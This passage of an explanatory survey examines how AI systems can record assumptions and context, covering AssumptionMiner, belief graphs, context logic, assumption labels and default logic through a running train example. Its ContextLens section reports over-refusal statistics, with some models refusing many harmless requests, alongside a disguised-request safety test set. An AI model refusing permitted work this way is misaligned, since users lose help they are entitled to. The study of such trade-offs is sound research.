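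Wu used edit distance to measure how much the code changed. This is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the old code into the new, divided by the length of the longer version. In the login example it was 0.40, compared with 0.85 when the model regenerated the whole function. Across all 180 tasks in the benchmark, the average was 0.244 for AssumptionMiner and 0.549 for full regeneration. Giving the model the complete code and asking it to make the one change came close to AssumptionMiner, at 0.306.

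Only 83.3% of the programs revised through these small edits compiled, while every program from the other methods did. Wu attributes most of the failures to cascading edits, in which changing one assumption invalidates the code behind another. In the login example, the rule that a wrong password returns "False" depended on the old hashing code. When the model replaced that code, the rule lost the lines it was linked to, and the function became inconsistent. Wu also did not test whether the revised programs did what the developer wanted. For a single change, asking a model to edit the complete code therefore seems safer, although it leaves no record of which assumption led to which edit.

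Changing one of the traveller's assumptions can also change another, because the delay and the walk share 25 minutes. If the traveller changes the delay to five minutes, the walk can take up to 20, so the recorded assumption that "the meeting is within a 15-minute walk" is out of date.

### How well AssumptionMiner finds assumptions

Wu's benchmark has 180 programming tasks with 676 assumptions. The usual measure for such a test is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the listed assumptions that are in the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the model found. If *P* is precision and *R* is recall,

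F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference list for the login program has five assumptions, and a model lists four, three of which match. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is about 0.67. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high, so a model can't do well by listing everything imaginable or by naming one safe item.

The best result without GPT-4o came from combining two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Their combined F1 score was 0.816, but an entry counted as a match whenever its category was right, so the false claim "tokens expire after an hour" could match the reference entry about MD5 because both concern security. When the description also had to identify the same decision, the score fell to 0.66.

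The stricter score is the better guide, because a program could match the higher one without reading any code. By Wu's counts, 86% of the tasks contain an assumption about input validation, 81% about error policy, 76% about performance and 75% about data format. A program that listed one assumption of each type for every task would make 720 guesses, and about 572 of them would match. That would give it an F1 score of about 0.82, the same as the real system's.

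That score is also approximate. A program judged whether two descriptions named the same decision by comparing their meanings numerically, with a cut-off chosen to fit 30 pairs that an author had labelled. Even on those pairs, it matched the labels only 80% of the time.

GPT-4o wrote all the reference lists, using AssumptionMiner's own prompt, so its score of 0.806 under the stricter rule partly measures its agreement with itself. Two developers, one of them an author, checked the 111 assumptions listed for 30 of the tasks. They removed two and corrected the category of eight. Nobody checked the other 567. The procedure did not ask the developers to add assumptions that GPT-4o had missed. Recall here means the share of GPT-4o's list that another model found, which may be larger than the share of all the assumptions in the code.

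The same problem affects Wu's comparison of prompts. In a preliminary test on the 30 tasks, the structured prompt scored 0.59, a plain request to list assumptions scored 0.41, and asking the model what it would have wanted to clarify before writing the code scored 0.37. The structured prompt had an advantage because it had also produced the reference lists. Still, the result is consistent with the suspicion that a bare `assumptions_made` field misses many assumptions.

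### From code to prose

Code suits this method unusually well because a program can divide it into parts, and a developer can run it with either choice to see whether the difference matters. The traveller's "yes" has no parts, so every assumption affects the whole answer. A longer reply might say which train to catch, when to leave home and whether to warn the host. Each sentence could depend on different assumptions, but someone would have to work out which. Wu's tasks were also short Python functions, averaging about 11 lines, and none of the six categories obviously covers a strike. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how well a model would list the assumptions behind prose.

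*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) links assumptions to conclusions in conversations. A language model classifies each message by what the message does, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. A conventional program then updates a record of which claims depend on which. When someone withdraws a claim, the program follows the links and flags everything that relied on it.

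In one scenario from He and colleagues, a team is choosing software that lets people edit a document together. Alice picks a design on three assumptions: documents will stay short, people will edit in short bursts, and the need for long-running documents is still unconfirmed. If that need is later confirmed, the third assumption is withdrawn, and the program should flag Alice's decision but not the team's separate decision about who has access. The researchers prove that the program flags exactly the claims with a recorded link to the withdrawn one. But if the language model fails to record a link, the program can't follow it. The main experiments tested whether models used updated facts, not whether the map contained people's unstated assumptions.

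Long calculations can use a similar record. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for theoretical physics that records its assumptions, derivations, code and corrections in a permanent ledger. Other agents check the entries, and a researcher can revise an assumption and rerun the computations. The paper notes that a well-organized record can document a flawed argument, and it does not present the ledger as proof that a result is correct.

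### Working backwards from the answer

Other methods look for statements from which the answer follows. If the statements fall short of the answer, something is missing, and it may be an unstated assumption. REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language Models with Rationality*, builds a network of such statements called a belief graph. Its treatment of a multiple-choice question about heating ice shows the steps:

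1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle."
2. It asks the model for premises that would together imply the statement. Here they are that heating ice will make it melt and that melting ice will result in a puddle.
3. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether the premises really imply the conclusion, and records a confidence for each reply.
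4. It repeats this for the premises, up to a fixed depth, and adds the opposite of each statement, such as "Heating ice will not leave a puddle."
5. A conventional program looks for contradictions and removes them as cheaply as possible.

In this example, the model called both premises true and accepted that they implied the conclusion, but called the conclusion false. The program can restore consistency by changing the label of a statement or by discarding a rule. Changing a statement *s* costs *c*ₛ, the confidence in its original label, and breaking a rule *r* costs *c*ᵣ, the confidence in the rule. The program chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

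total cost = Σ *c*ₛ (changed statements) + Σ *c*ᵣ (broken rules)

Suppose the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8 for the premises, 0.9 for the rule and 0.4 for the claim that there will be no puddle. Changing the last label carries a penalty of 0.4, less than any other single change, so the program concludes that there will be a puddle. REFLEX did the same with the real confidences and chose the correct option.

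The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of questions, using a model with 11 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They measured consistency as the proportion of rules with premises labelled true whose conclusion was also labelled true. Across the three sets, consistency rose from 85.7–88.2% to 95.9–96.6%. Removing contradictions made the answers easier to follow, but accuracy changed by at most one percentage point on any set.

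REFLEX improves on a list at the end of an answer because the system picks its final answer from the repaired graph. The graph therefore shows how the whole system reached the answer, though Kassner and colleagues don't claim that it shows the language model's internal workings. The graph can still lack an important premise. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers and found a missing rule in about 30% of them. For example, when asked which loss a human cannot survive, the system chose "a lung" over "the liver" because the graph did not include the rule that a person can live with one lung. The graphs are also large, averaging more than 350 nodes per question, and the researchers did not test whether the graphs help users.

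Several later systems develop parts of this approach. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the consistency check to several questions about the same case. A model translates each answer's commitments into logic, and a solver checks them all together. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the graph represents assumptions separately from evidence and claims, and changing an assumption automatically revises the strength of the main conclusion. VeriCoT translates a model's written reasoning into logic and looks for the premises behind each step.

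### Microtheories

A microtheory is a list of general statements that help answer many questions on the same topic, whereas a belief graph covers one question. In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) extracted such lists from GPT-4 for school science and medicine. They gave the model several hundred exam questions on each subject and asked for facts that would support the correct answers. They then filtered out sentences about particular cases, such as "the man is running". Removing paraphrases and facts that followed from others reduced the science list from 20,561 statements to 8,722.

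That is still too many to read, so the researchers also made shorter lists of up to 1,000 statements, choosing those that best supported the training answers. A program searches a list together with Wikipedia for statements that imply an answer, and builds a tree of the steps from those statements to the answer.

With Wikipedia alone, the program could find support for 84% of the correct answers to new science questions. Adding the full list raised this to 92%. When the program had to choose the answers itself, the full list raised its accuracy from 69.2% to 78%. The science test had only 249 questions, so each gain amounts to roughly 20 questions. A list of 1,000 statements raised accuracy to 73%, and lists of 100 or 500 generally didn't help. Shorter lists are easier for a person to check, but they improve accuracy less.

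In medicine, the complete list also helped the program find support for more answers, but increasing the length of the shorter lists did not clearly help. Medical questions depend more often on specific facts, such as the symptoms of a rare disease, than on principles that apply to many questions. The researchers estimated that building a list with a key fact for 90% of questions would take 940 training questions in science and 8,953 in medicine.

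Even scientific conclusions rarely follow from general principles alone. To conclude that a dropped pencil will fall, for example, one needs to know about gravity and also that a pencil is denser than air. Weir and colleagues rely on Wikipedia for specific facts like the pencil's density, but an encyclopedia doesn't cover short-lived facts, such as whether the 7:40 train will run this Friday.

### What the traveller would see

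The table applies each method to the traveller's question. None of the researchers tested their systems on questions like this one, so the entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | What the traveller would see | If the delay becomes 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Output field | A list of assumptions, with no link to the "yes" | The "yes" stays until someone asks again |
| Record in the style of AssumptionMiner | "The train is at most ten minutes late", with "20 minutes late" as an alternative | A model rewrites the "yes" |
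| Belief graph | A chain of statements from the timetable to an arrival before ten | The chain no longer supports the "yes" |
| Microtheory | General statements such as "Trains can arrive late" | Nothing, since the list isn't about this train |

The record is the easiest to act on because it gives the traveller something to change. Its usefulness depends on whether the alternative would change the answer. "Five minutes late" is also realistic but would not change it, and Wu's prompt does not require an alternative that would. The record also contains no argument, so if the model omits the walk, the remaining records look just as complete.

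A belief graph has a better chance of exposing that omission. Its chain might be: the 7:40 runs on Friday, it is due at 9:35, it is at most ten minutes late, and the walk takes 15 minutes, so the traveller arrives by ten. If the walk is left out, the last step clearly doesn't follow, but a missing premise about the delay is easier to overlook. These systems use textual entailment, a looser relation than logical proof, in which some statements "reasonably imply" another. Many people would accept that a train due at 9:35 and a 15-minute walk imply an arrival at 9:50. If the model accepts this too, the assumption that the train is on time never enters the graph. The test can therefore pass a chain that omits the defaults people don't think to mention.

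REFLEX would also prompt the model to judge whether each statement is true. That is reasonable for "ice melts when heated", but the model can't determine whether Friday's train will be late. A confident "true" would make the graph look settled where the traveller most needs to check it. If the traveller marks the ten-minute limit as false, that removes the support for "yes" but doesn't establish "no". To support "no", the system needs another chain, from a 20-minute delay to an arrival at 10:10.

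The microtheory would omit the most important assumption, "the 7:40 runs this Friday", because its filter removes sentences of that kind. It could still serve as a checklist. Someone who runs a travel service could review a few hundred statements about delays, strikes and connections once, then use them to check many answers for gaps.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses two tests that could improve the traveller's list. When a model breaks a claim into parts, the parts together should imply the claim, and the claim should imply each part. "At most ten minutes late" and "at most a 15-minute walk" pass the first test, given that the train runs and is due at 9:35. They fail the second because the traveller would also arrive on time with a 12-minute delay and a ten-minute walk. The combined limit of 25 minutes for the delay and the walk passes both tests and gives the traveller a single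 figure to check.

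## How can the context of an answer be written down explicitly?

A list of assumptions applies to only one answer. If the traveller also asks about the 8:10, the model has to list the timetable, the date and the walk again. Naming the context instead lets a program store it, compare it with other contexts and use it for many answers. Logicians have done this with formulas, builders of problem-solving programs with sets of assumptions, and statisticians with conditional probabilities. A more recent proposal is to label the context of the texts a language model learns from.

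### Truth in a context

John McCarthy, who described the qualification problem, also worked on a logic of contexts. His *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) uses the formula *ist*(*c*, *p*) to mean that the proposition *p* is true in the context *c*. He and Saša Buvač later expanded the paper into a chapter of *Computing Natural Language* (Aliseda, van Glabbeek and Westerstahl, 1998). In one of their examples, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of American legal history.

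The traveller's train can have two contexts as well:

*c*₀ : *ist*(*ordinary-Friday*, "the 7:40 arrives at 9:35")

*c*₀ : *ist*(*strike-Friday*, "the 7:40 arrives at 10:15")

The *c*₀ before the colon is the outer context, in which someone asserts the whole formula. Attaching a context to each arrival time lets a program store both times without contradiction.

A context can specify what words mean as well as which facts hold. In one of McCarthy's contexts, "at Stanford" means working there, and in another it means being there now. The traveller's context could likewise specify that "making" a meeting means being there when it starts.

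Some questions have no answer in a given context. The maiden name of Justice Holmes's mother was Jackson, and that would still be true if everyone had forgotten it. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, the name of Holmes's mother has no value. The timetable also has no value for Friday's delay, so a program that treats the missing value as zero adds the assumption that the train will be on time.

To reason with a context, a program enters it, draws conclusions there, and leaves:

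```
c0              : ist(ordinary-Friday, arrives(7:40, 9:35))
   (enter)
ordinary-Friday : arrives(7:40, 9:35)
ordinary-Friday : walk = 15 minutes
ordinary-Friday : at-door(traveller, 9:50)
   (leave)
c0              : ist(ordinary-Friday, at-door(traveller, 9:50))
```

When the program leaves a context, it has to reattach the context's name to the conclusion. A model that just answers "yes" has skipped this last step, so the traveller doesn't learn which context the conclusion came from. McCarthy and Buvač point out that people cope with a missing context by choosing whichever one makes the speaker's words sensible. They doubt that computers should usually make assertions that have to be interpreted this way.

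### Carrying a statement into another context

A lifting axiom is a rule for what a statement in one context implies in another. McCarthy and Buvač illustrate it with an imaginary jet engine that has a "price" in both General Electric's database and the US Navy's. General Electric's price is $3,600,000 without spare parts. The Navy's is meant to include a set of fan blades ($5,000) and a two-year warranty ($6,000), so copying General Electric's figure would be wrong. The lifting axiom adds the blades and warranty to that figure, giving a price of $3,611,000 in the Navy's context.

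For the train, a lifting axiom could carry arrival times from the timetable, which has no dates, to a particular day:

*ist*(*timetable*, *arrives*(*x*, *t*)) ∧ *in-force*(*timetable*, *day*) → *arrives*(*x*, *t*, *day*)

If the timetable lists train *x* as arriving at time *t*, and the timetable is in force on a given day, then *x* arrives at *t* on that day. Writing the rule makes explicit the assumption that the timetable is in force, which is easy to miss when reading 9:35 off a page. The rule still doesn't account for delays. McCarthy and Buvač expect useful lifting rules to be defaults, meaning rules that have exceptions.

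Their own text shows how easily a statement can change contexts without such a rule. In the 1993 paper, McCarthy said he believed at the time of writing that George Bush was president. The 1998 chapter repeats this, although Bill Clinton had been president for five years by then.

Contexts can also absorb the conditions of a rule. *Assuming*(*c*, *p*) is a context like *c* in which *p* is taken for granted. Let *c* be a context in which the walk takes 15 minutes and the train is due at 9:35:

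```
c                                         : runs ∧ delay ≤ 10 → in-time
assuming(c, runs)                         : delay ≤ 10 → in-time
assuming(assuming(c, runs), delay ≤ 10)   : in-time
```

Each line moves a condition out of the formula and into the name of the context, until only "yes" is left after the colon. Reading the lines upwards moves the conditions back into the formula, which logicians call discharging an assumption. McCarthy and Buvač do the same with a rule that people can fly if they have a ticket and are wearing clothes, where a program can usually assume the second condition.

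The idea also applies to plans. Suppose one program has a list of the equipment that must travel from Rome, an air force base in New York State, to Frankfurt, and another has the best route. Their combined plan assumes that the best route is fast enough. Roboticists call this a kindness assumption, because it relies on conditions being favorable. If the delivery becomes urgent, a lifting axiom makes the plan conditional, so that the equipment goes by this route if it will arrive on time.

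These rules can restore a condition only if someone has noticed it is missing. McCarthy and Buvač leave open which context a program should start in and how it would discover that the context contains a doubtful assumption.

McCarthy and Buvač's treatment of conversation has the same limit. Asking a question creates a context in which "yes" is equivalent to the proposition asked about. In their example, General Electric tells the Air Force that its bid for an engine is $4 million. The Air Force asks whether that includes spares, and the company says yes. Until then, "price" could have meant the price with or without spares. The two speakers' context has only the one word "price", so McCarthy and Buvač have to state the difference in another context, which has a separate term for each meaning. The two senses of "make my meeting" would also need separate terms in another context.

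### Cyc and the missing outermost context

McCarthy and Buvač distinguish poor contexts, which can be described completely, from rich contexts, such as conversations, which cannot. They hope only to say some things about a rich context.

Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that people have been writing in logical form since the 1980s, has used poor contexts on a large scale. R. V. Guha built them into Cyc as microtheories, each covering a limited subject. According to *A Logical AI Approach to Context* (McCarthy, 1996), this let someone enter knowledge about cars, for example, without considering everything else, while others could still use that knowledge in a wider context. The microtheories that Weir and colleagues extracted from GPT-4 are also collections of general statements, but they have no lifting rules.

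One of McCarthy's microtheories is about toy blocks. It contains the rules that a block on another block is above it, and that if *x* is above *y* and *y* is above *z*, *x* is above *z*. Nothing moves in this theory, so its statements don't need times. When the theory is used for a robot that moves blocks, a lifting axiom adds the situation to each statement, so that "*x* is on *y*" becomes "*x* is on *y* in situation *s*". Whoever writes the theory therefore doesn't have to foresee its use for robots.

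Such a theory still depends on unstated assumptions, including gravity, since "above" means little without it. People can drop such assumptions, and they thought about weightlessness long before anyone travelled in space. McCarthy wanted programs to be able to do the same by treating their current context as an object and stepping outside it. That step takes place in a further context, with assumptions of its own. He concluded that there is no universal context, and therefore none in which every assumption could be written down. Recanati's reading of Searle leads to a similar regress, but McCarthy considered it harmless, since a program can always step out once more. He wrote that the question of when it should do so was "entirely an open subject".

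Hirst (1997) objected to the whole approach. He said that McCarthy and Buvač decline to define context but treat contexts as containers that a program can enter, leave and nest. He called this an assumption so deep that they never mention it. McCarthy had already explained why he offered no definition: mathematicians don't ask what an element of a group is either, only what rules it obeys. This is a fair reply for a timetable or a database, whose boundaries someone has drawn, but it is weaker for a question. Rules for entering and leaving contexts can't settle whether a strike belongs in the context, because that depends on whether the traveller is asking about this Friday or about commuting next year.

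### Conclusions labelled with their assumptions

When a program enters a context, it sets aside its reasons for believing the statements in it, and it must attach those reasons to its conclusions when it leaves. McCarthy compared this with truth maintenance systems, which are programs that record where each conclusion came from, while a separate problem solver draws the conclusions.

Early truth maintenance systems marked every statement as believed or not believed and kept only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare Friday with and without a strike, a program had to switch the whole set. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that instead stores each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it, so a program can consider many contexts at once.

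He calls a set of assumptions an environment, and a contradictory one a nogood. A justification records that certain statements together imply another. The label of a statement is a list of environments, and it has to meet four conditions:

- **Consistent:** no environment in the list is contradictory.
- **Sound:** the statement follows from each environment in the list.
- **Complete:** any other consistent environment that implies the statement contains one from the list.
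- **Minimal:** no environment in the list contains another.

Suppose the traveller could take a taxi instead of walking, and a coach might replace the train during a strike. There are six assumptions:

| Letter | Assumption |
|---|---|
| R | The 7:40 runs on Friday |
| P | The 7:40 is at most ten minutes late |
| W | The walk takes at most 15 minutes |
| T | A taxi is free and takes at most five minutes |
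| K | The drivers strike |
| B | During a strike, a coach reaches the station by 9:45 |

The problem solver supplies four justifications:

```
R, P                          ⇒  at the station by 9:45
K, B                          ⇒  at the station by 9:45
at the station by 9:45, W     ⇒  I arrive in time
at the station by 9:45, T     ⇒  I arrive in time
```

"At the station by 9:45" has the label {R, P}, {K, B}. Combining each of these environments with W or T gives four candidates for "I arrive in time":

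{R, P, W}, {R, P, T}, {K, B, W}, {K, B, T}

Now suppose that a strike cancels the 7:40, and that stranded passengers take all the taxis. Then {R, K} and {K, T} are nogoods. The candidate {K, B, T} contains {K, T}, so the program strikes it out. The label of "I arrive in time" is therefore

{R, P, W}, {R, P, T}, {K, B, W}

The larger set {R, P, W, T} also supports the conclusion, but the label leaves it out because {R, P, W} is enough without T.

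If the meeting turns out to be a 25-minute walk away, W is false, but the answer is still yes because {R, P, T} remains. The program only has to check whether the assumptions the traveller still accepts include one of the sets in the label, without working through the journey again. On a day without a strike, both remaining sets contain R and P, so those are the assumptions to check. The answer depends on the walk only if there are no taxis.

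If the 7:40 is 20 minutes late, P is false and the traveller has no supporting set left for a day without a strike. As in a belief graph, losing that support doesn't show that the answer is no. De Kleer rules out a statement only if adding it would cause a contradiction. He also distinguishes deciding to assume something from the thing assumed, so the traveller can stop relying on a taxi without claiming that there won't be one.

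Contradictions can help work out what went wrong. If the traveller takes the 7:40, walks, and arrives late, then {R, P, W} becomes a nogood, and at least one of its members was false. De Kleer had used this method in an earlier program for finding faults in electronic circuits, where each assumption was that a particular component worked. A contradiction here removes support only from the conclusions that depend on the contradictory set, whereas in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

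The label is complete only relative to the justifications, so if the problem solver leaves out P, the label does too, as with belief graphs. Separate limits on the delay and the walk also make the label too strict. With a five-minute taxi ride, the train could be 20 minutes late, but the label still allows at most ten. Finer assumptions about the delay would help, but they soon make the record large. Six assumptions have 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. The program doesn't have to list them all, but a label can still become far too long to read. DeCoste (1991) addressed these "label explosions" in a later version of the system.

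### A probability given background information

A label cannot show how likely its assumptions are. Statisticians write *P*(*Q* | *I*) for the probability that *Q* is true given background information *I*. Here *Q* is "the traveller is at the door by ten".

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the operator cancels 2% of its Friday trains, and 90% of the trains that run are at most ten minutes late. With a 15-minute walk,

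*P*(*Q* | *I*) = 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882

Now suppose that 96% of the trains that run are at most 20 minutes late, and that a five-minute taxi is free half the time. The taxi helps in the 6% of cases where the delay is between ten and 20 minutes:

*P*(*Q* | *I*) = 0.98 × (0.90 + 0.06 × 0.5) = 0.911

If the strike diverts the 7:40 and delays it until 10:15, the traveller can't arrive in time. If there is a 30% chance of that strike, and the traveller walks, the probability of arriving in time is 0.7 × 0.882, or about 0.62.

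| Background information | Probability of being in time |
|---|---|
| No strike, 15-minute walk | 0.88 |
| No strike, taxi free half the time | 0.91 |
| 30% chance of a strike, 15-minute walk | 0.62 |
| Strike certain, 15-minute walk | 0 |

The calculation shows which assumption is more worth checking, whereas the label gives both equal standing. In the first row, the probability would rise from 0.88 to only 0.90 if the traveller could be sure that the train will run, but to 0.98 if they could be sure that a train that runs will be at most ten minutes late.

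The taxi calculation itself assumes that taxis are as easy to find after a late train as after a punctual one. If a late train leaves a crowd at the taxi rank, and a taxi is free only one time in ten, the probability is 0.888, so the taxi hardly helps. The traveller couldn't tell this from the formula. The 90% also depends on which past trains were counted, perhaps every Friday last year or only the Fridays since the timetable changed. The letter *I* stands for both the assumption about taxis and the choice of trains. It shows that the probability depends on background information, but someone still has to write that information out.

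### Labels in the training data

Language models are also built on conditional probabilities, since they learn to predict text from the text before it. *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, a LessWrong forum post by a researcher in the theory of agents, proposes making the conditions explicit. If someone asks ChatGPT for a news article from 2030, the reader can't tell whether the result continues trends in real news, borrows from science fiction, or is just meant to sound plausible and helpful.

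Under the proposal, developers would label each training text with its author, date, type and topic wherever they know them. An ordinary model continues whatever text it receives, whereas the proposed model would receive data and a query, such as "infer the date" or "infer the text", as separate inputs. Someone could then ask for a text with the type "news article" and the date 2030.

The traveller's request might look like this:

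```
data:   type = operator's service notice
        date in force = this Friday
        train = 7:40
query:  infer the text
```

The traveller can see that the answer is for this Friday and change the date to next Friday. But the output would only be the model's guess at what such a notice contains. The post gives the same warning about 2030. The model has never seen a text from that year, so nobody knows how it will extrapolate, and it may still draw on science fiction. The post claims only that users would have a better chance of getting what they ask for.

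Conditioning on several labels at once takes extra training because the labels can interact. For example, how texts vary with date and how they vary with type are not enough to work out what news articles from a given date are like. The post therefore proposes training on many combinations of labels.

The model should also infer nothing from the fact that a label is present or missing. If most of the texts with a named author are academic papers, a model could learn to write in an academic style whenever a user names an author, which adds an assumption about style that the user never stated. The post suggests estimating the missing labels during training, together with everything else the model learns. If the traveller leaves out the "train" label, that should mean any train, not the kind of train that people usually leave unlabelled.

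The proposal includes a check that labels and texts agree in both directions. If the model writes a notice for this Friday and then infers the date from that notice, it should rate that Friday as a likely date. One reader objected that a text giving only a weekday and the phase of the moon can't identify its date. That is a problem only if the model has to name a single date. If it gives probabilities, it should spread them over all the dates that fit.

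The post also proposes that answers should stay the same when someone rewords the query, but notes that much depends on what counts as a rewording. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy" and "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy" seem to express the same supposition, but they hold different facts fixed, so a model trained to treat them alike would give wrong answers.

This proposal has not been tested in experiments. Work by Oh and colleagues on retrieved documents suggests one difficulty, since their models often treated the date when a tool collected a page as the date of its contents. Those models had not been trained on consistent labels, so the result isn't direct evidence against the proposal, but it does suggest that a label reading just "date" would be too vague.

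### Training a model to write the context

Few users would fill in such labels for an everyday question. In *Learning to Extract Context for Context-Aware LLM Inference*, Kim, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained a small model called ContextLens to write a passage of context from the user's request alone. A second model reads the request and the passage, then writes the answer. The passage covers what the user wants, what is unclear and what the risks are. It also covers whether to answer, ask for clarification or refuse, and how to do so safely.

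The training works by reconstruction. ContextLens reads a request and writes a passage and an answer. The researchers cut the request in two at a random point and give the longer piece, along with the passage, to another model, which has to reconstruct the whole request and answer it. ContextLens earns a reward of

similarity of the reconstructed request to the original + safety of its own answer + safety of the other model's answer

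An answer counts as safe if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. If the passage simply copies the longer piece of the request, the reward is zero.

The researchers tested the passages only on decisions about whether to refuse. One of their test sets, WildJailbreak, contains disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. The table shows the percentage of each kind that four models answered with and without a passage from ContextLens.

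| Answering model | Harmful, alone | Harmful, with passage | Harmless, alone | Harmless, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.5 | 17.6 | 87.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.4 | 35.0 | 99.5 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.2 | 17.8 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 34.4 | 99.1 | 96.2 |

The passage prevented many harmful answers from GPT-4o but also caused a few unnecessary refusals. The smallest model began refusing nearly half of the harmless requests. Llama answered more requests, both harmful and harmless.

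On a set of openly harmful requests, ContextLens reduced harmful answers by an average of 5.6 percentage points across the four models. The paper's headline figure is less impressive than it sounds because almost all of the reduction came from Llama, whose rate of harmful answers fell from 22.7% to 1.6%. The other three models' rates changed by less than one point each, and one rose slightly.

Training was not always necessary either. When GPT-4o wrote its own passage from a fixed template, it answered 18.8% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests and 95.7% of the harmless ones, clearly better than with ContextLens. GPT-4o is much larger than ContextLens, which has three billion parameters, so producing the passage with ContextLens may still take less compute. All four answering models date from 2024, and newer ones may benefit less or more.

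It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the context. The passage recommends whether to answer or refuse, so the second model may just be following that recommendation. A passage that reads better also does not necessarily lead to better decisions. When Kim and colleagues dropped the reward for reconstruction, a judge model's rating of the passages fell from 8.7 to 5.7 out of 10, while the average safety score of the answers rose slightly, from 93.1 to 93.5.

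For the traveller's question, such a passage might note that the user wants to be at a meeting by ten and that "Friday" is ambiguous. It couldn't include news of a strike, because ContextLens receives only the request. The traveller could still read the passage and correct it before the second model answers, more easily than they could edit a formula.

### What the traveller can see and change

The table compares the methods on the traveller's question. Only ContextLens is a system that works on ordinary English, and nobody has tested any of the methods on this example.

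| Method | What the traveller can see | What the traveller can change | What is still left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ist*(*c*, *p*) | The name of the context and the statements in it | The context, or the rule that carries a statement into it | Most of a rich context, and the reason for choosing it |
| Assumption labels | Every recorded set of assumptions that supports the answer | Any assumption, with an immediate check of what survives | Assumptions missing from the justifications, and how likely each one is |
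| *P*(*Q* \| *I*) | How likely the answer is | Any figure in the calculation | Most of *I*, such as where the figures come from |
| Labelled training data | The type, date and other labels behind a text | Any label | How the model extrapolates, and facts newer than its training |
| ContextLens | A passage about the user's aim, ambiguities and risks | The wording of the passage | Anything that the request gives no hint of |

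A program could combine these methods by naming Friday's timetable as the context, using labels to find the alternatives, and using probabilities to decide which assumption to mention first. With the invented figures, the reply might be, "Yes, about nine times out of ten on the ordinary Friday timetable. The main risk is a delay of more than ten minutes, and a taxi would help if you can get one."

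That is short enough to read and specific enough for the traveller to correct. It also relies on the word "ordinary", so the traveller knows to expect a normal Friday without seeing a list of what would make a Friday abnormal.

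## Why is "normally" hard to write in formal logic?

The traveller understands "the ordinary Friday timetable" because they know that trains normally run. A program that reasons in logic needs that knowledge written as a formula or a rule, and the obvious ways of writing it fail. Since the late 1970s, logicians have developed logics for defaults. These handle trains and strikes well, provided that someone has already decided what "normally" means in the sentence.

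### Why classical logic isn't enough

Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, considers writing "birds fly" as "all birds fly". Penguins are birds, and they don't fly. Together these sentences imply that there are no penguins, so a single penguin produces a contradiction. The alternative is to list the exceptions:

*bird*(*x*) ∧ ¬*penguin*(*x*) ∧ ¬*ostrich*(*x*) ∧ … → *flies*(*x*)

Nobody can finish this list of exceptions. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, mentions birds whose feet are encased in concrete, which few people would think to include. Even a complete list would not be enough. Suppose a program knows only that Tweety is a bird. To conclude that she flies, it has to prove that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on, and it doesn't have the information to do so.

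The same happens with "a scheduled train runs unless there is a strike, a flood, …". On Wednesday nobody can prove that there will be no strike on Friday, so the program never predicts that a train will run. Antoniou's *A Tutorial on Default Logics* gives the example of German football organisers, who expect a match to take place unless there is snow in the stadium. If they first had to prove there would be no snow, they could not schedule any matches in winter.

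Rewording the formula doesn't help, because classical logic is monotonic. Let *A* and *B* be sets of premises, and let *A* ⊢ *p* mean that *p* follows from *A*. Then

if *A* ⊢ *p* and *A* ⊆ *B*, then *B* ⊢ *p*

In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, because the original proof still holds. People, however, drop default conclusions when they learn more. In McCarthy's example, someone hires you to build a bird cage, and you plan to put a top on it until you learn that the bird is a penguin. Similarly, the traveller expects the 7:40 to run, given what they know on Wednesday, but stops expecting it on learning that a strike has cancelled it. If what they knew on Wednesday implied in classical logic that the train runs, that conclusion would still follow after the news, and the news would only create a contradiction.

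### Reiter's default rules

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treats conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His rules have three parts:

```
prerequisite : justification
----------------------------
         conclusion
```

You may draw the conclusion if you believe the prerequisite and the justification is consistent with everything you believe. "A scheduled train normally runs" becomes

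```
scheduled(x) : runs(x)
----------------------
       runs(x)
```

Suppose a program is told that the 7:40 train is scheduled and that it will not run if there is a strike, but not whether there is a strike. A default rule lets the program conclude that a scheduled train will run if that is consistent with the facts it has, so it concludes that the 7:40 will run. If someone then adds that there is a strike, it follows by classical logic that the train will not run. The default rule no longer applies, and the program withdraws its earlier conclusion.

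Before the news arrives, the program also infers that there will be no strike, although nobody told it so, because it believes that the train will run and that a strike would prevent this. One could instead write the assumption into the rule by using "there is no strike" as the justification, as Antoniou's football rule does with "there is no snow". That makes the assumption easy to see, but the rule then covers only strikes, and a flood would need a further justification. The rule with "runs" as its justification handles any obstacle that the facts describe.

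"Everything you believe" includes the conclusions of other default rules, so the order in which a program applies its rules can matter. Reiter calls an acceptable set of beliefs an extension. Antoniou shows how to build one:

1. Start with the facts and whatever follows from them by classical logic.
2. Find an unused rule whose prerequisite is among the current beliefs and whose justification is consistent with them. Add its conclusion and whatever follows.
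3. Repeat until no unused rule applies.
4. Check that no later conclusion contradicts a justification used earlier. If one does, discard the attempt.

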